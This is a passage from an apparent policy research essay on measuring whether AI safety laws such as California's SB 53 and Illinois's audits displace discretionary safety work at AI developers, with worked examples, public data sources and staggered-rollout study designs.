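| Authority | Share of written safety objections that changed a decision | Managers accept trivial objections and talk people out of serious ones | Have an outsider read a sample and judge how much each change cost the company |
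| Openness | Share of near misses in the system logs that staff also reported | The company keeps fewer logs | Check that logging hasn't shrunk |

The openness indicator measures the share of near misses that staff report, because the number of reports alone is ambiguous. If reports fall from 40 to 20 a year, the models may have become safer or staff may have become afraid to report. Suppose an outsider finds 50 near misses in the logs in the first year and 25 in the second. Staff reported 80 percent of them in both years, so they are probably as open as before.

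Nobody should attach a penalty or a bonus to these figures, given what happened when banks' own risk estimates determined their capital. The researcher should also withhold the individual records from the regulator's enforcement staff, or the team will fill in its time sheets with an investigation in mind.

### Two developers, before and after a law

Suppose a new law covers one developer but not another. Before the law, each team does 100 staff-weeks of safety work a quarter.

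| Staff-weeks a quarter | Before | After | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Covered developer: required work | 30 | 55 | +25 |
| Covered developer: discretionary work | 70 | 65 | −5 |
| Other developer: the same kinds of task that the law requires | 30 | 35 | +5 |
| Other developer: all other safety work | 70 | 80 | +10 |

At the covered developer, the displacement ratio (discretionary weeks lost per required week added) is 5/25, or 0.2. The law seems to have displaced very little discretionary work.

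But the other developer's work grew without the law. If the covered developer's work would have grown in the same way, it would have reached 35 weeks of required tasks and 80 weeks of discretionary work. On that assumption, the law added 55 − 35 = 20 required weeks and removed 80 − 65 = 15 discretionary ones. Net of the trend, the ratio of discretionary weeks lost to required weeks added is 15/20, or 0.75. Most of the loss does not appear in the covered developer's own figures because it was research that never started.

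Total safety work at the covered developer still rose, from 100 to 120 weeks. It would have reached 115 without the law, so the law added only 5 of the 20 extra weeks. This agrees with the ratio, since a quarter of the 20 required weeks were a net addition. Whether the law was worthwhile depends on what the 20 weeks of required work found and what the 15 weeks of displaced research would have found.

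Even if these figures were exact, a single hiring decision at the other developer, which the law doesn't cover, could change the conclusion. One full-time researcher works 13 weeks in a quarter. If that developer had hired one more person for discretionary work, that work would have risen to 93 weeks, the ratio would be 1.4, and the law would appear to have reduced total safety work. If it had hired one person fewer, the ratio would be 0.1, and the law would appear to have displaced very little discretionary work.

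The law may also have affected the other developer, which might have hired researchers who left the covered company because they disliked the paperwork, or begun to run the listed tests because it expected the law to cover it soon. Even if the law had no effect, the covered company would still do worse than the other developer half the time.

The records will contain errors. Suppose the researcher asks each of the eight people on a team about one randomly chosen day a week, instead of keeping a full record. Each quarterly figure for discretionary work would have a margin of error of about 8 staff-weeks, more than the 5-week fall she is trying to detect. Averaging over a year would halve the margin, but she would need a year of data from both before and after the law, and the fall would still be hard to distinguish from chance.

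### What the public can see in late 2026

Nobody has published records like these for an AI developer. The public data come from documents that companies wrote for other reasons, and from outsiders who count or grade them.

System cards have the most detail. A researcher can list the tests in each card, mark those that no standard required, and see which of them disappear from one model to the next. She can sometimes learn how long outside evaluators had to test a model, as SecureBio disclosed for OpenAI's Astra. This gives her a rough indicator of discretionary testing and a rougher one of openness. But a missing test may mean that the team dropped it or that a lawyer removed it from the card. SB 53 has also made such reports compulsory, so the cards may have grown longer without any change in the safety work.

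Comparing successive versions of safety frameworks can indicate changes in formal authority. Researchers could repeat METR's count of the frameworks with halting conditions every year, using the original as a baseline because it came just before SB 53 took effect. Changes in the count may have causes other than the law, however. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause soon after the law took effect, but Holden Karnofsky had begun pushing for that change well before, so the timing is weak evidence that the law caused it.

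Figures on staffing are scarce and irregular. In August 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune that the number of OpenAI staff working on the long-term safety of very powerful AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16 that year. He had left the company and was critical of it, and people could disagree about whom to count. If he was roughly right, the group shrank by nearly half more than a year before California's law took effect. Had the same thing happened in 2026, many people would have blamed the law. LinkedIn profiles are another possible source, and Andrew Trask used them to estimate total staff numbers for the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. But job titles don't show how people spend their time, and companies often rename teams.

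Staff surveys would be the best evidence on motivation, but AI developers do not seem to publish any. The comments on the "Pacing the Frontier" letter describe pressure on safety staff but don't show what share of them feel it. Boeing's 2016 survey of undue pressure shows how useful such a survey could be, since its figure could have served as a baseline for later years. The public learned of that survey only through a congressional investigation.

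The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter limits on AI, is one of several organisations that rate AI companies. Its AI Safety Index, published since December 2024, contains grades from a panel of outside experts. The grades are more useful for comparing companies in the same year than for following one company over time, because the first edition had 42 indicators and the second had 33. The graders also rely mainly on what companies disclose, so a law that forces a developer to publish more can improve its grade even if its safety team is doing less research than before.

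Researchers can use public data to track changes in formal commitments fairly well and changes in published testing roughly. The data contain almost no information about how staff divide their time, what they are afraid to write down, or whether managers listen to them.

Some better data are coming. From 2027, California must publish yearly summaries of the critical safety incidents that developers report and of whistleblowers' reports to the Attorney General. These could indicate openness, but the state has to combine and anonymise the figures, so nobody will be able to compare companies. From 2028, the Illinois auditors will examine the authority of safety staff, and they could also ask for time records. An embedded assessor could ask for the same records if her agreement with the developer allowed it.

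### Whether the staggered dates help

The laws take effect at different times, from August 2025 for the EU's duties on general-purpose models to January 2028 for the Illinois audits. These staggered dates look like a natural experiment.

Staggered dates are useful when a standard reaches different companies at different times, as the Norwegian checklist did with surgeons. The AI laws mostly reach the same few companies at once, because each law applies to every large developer that does business in its jurisdiction, and the largest do business in all of them. That leaves no company outside the law for comparison, so a researcher can only compare each company with its own past, which includes the Hugging Face attack, the White House Accord, California's lawsuit and a race to release new models. Any of these could change a safety team more than a reporting duty would.

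Comparing tasks within one company is unreliable when a law displaces safety work, because displacement reduces the work used as the benchmark. A law covers some risks and not others, so a researcher could ask whether covered work grew faster than uncovered work. Suppose a team moves 10 staff-weeks from uncovered research to covered tests. Covered work gains 20 weeks relative to uncovered work, which looks like a large effect, but the total has not changed.

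A developer that crosses SB 53's revenue threshold provides a slightly better test, because it takes on the law's heaviest duties in a year when its rivals' duties stay the same. But a company whose revenue is growing fast enough to cross the threshold is probably hiring in every department, and only a few companies will ever cross it.

A government could test the effect of a requirement by randomly staggering when developers must comply. Illinois could require a randomly chosen half of the large developers to complete their first audit early in 2028 and the rest a year later. With six developers, there are 20 ways to choose the three that go first. If audits had no effect, there would be only a 1 in 20 chance that the three early companies showed the three largest falls in discretionary work. Six companies could not provide stronger evidence than that, and even one exception to the pattern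 would weaken it. Legislators might also dislike delaying an audit of a company they are worried about, although the delay would last only a year.

Developers could get some evidence sooner by copying the Norwegian trial internally. A company could introduce a new internal reporting rule to its biology, cyber and monitoring teams in random order, a few months apart, and record what each team does before and after. This would test the rule at only one company, and the teams would need separate staff so that work didn't move between them.

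It is too late to collect a new baseline for SB 53, but a researcher could partly reconstruct one from developers' calendars, test records and computing logs from 2025, if the developers have kept them. Researchers can still get a baseline for the Illinois audits if the companies begin recording their safety work by the start of 2027.
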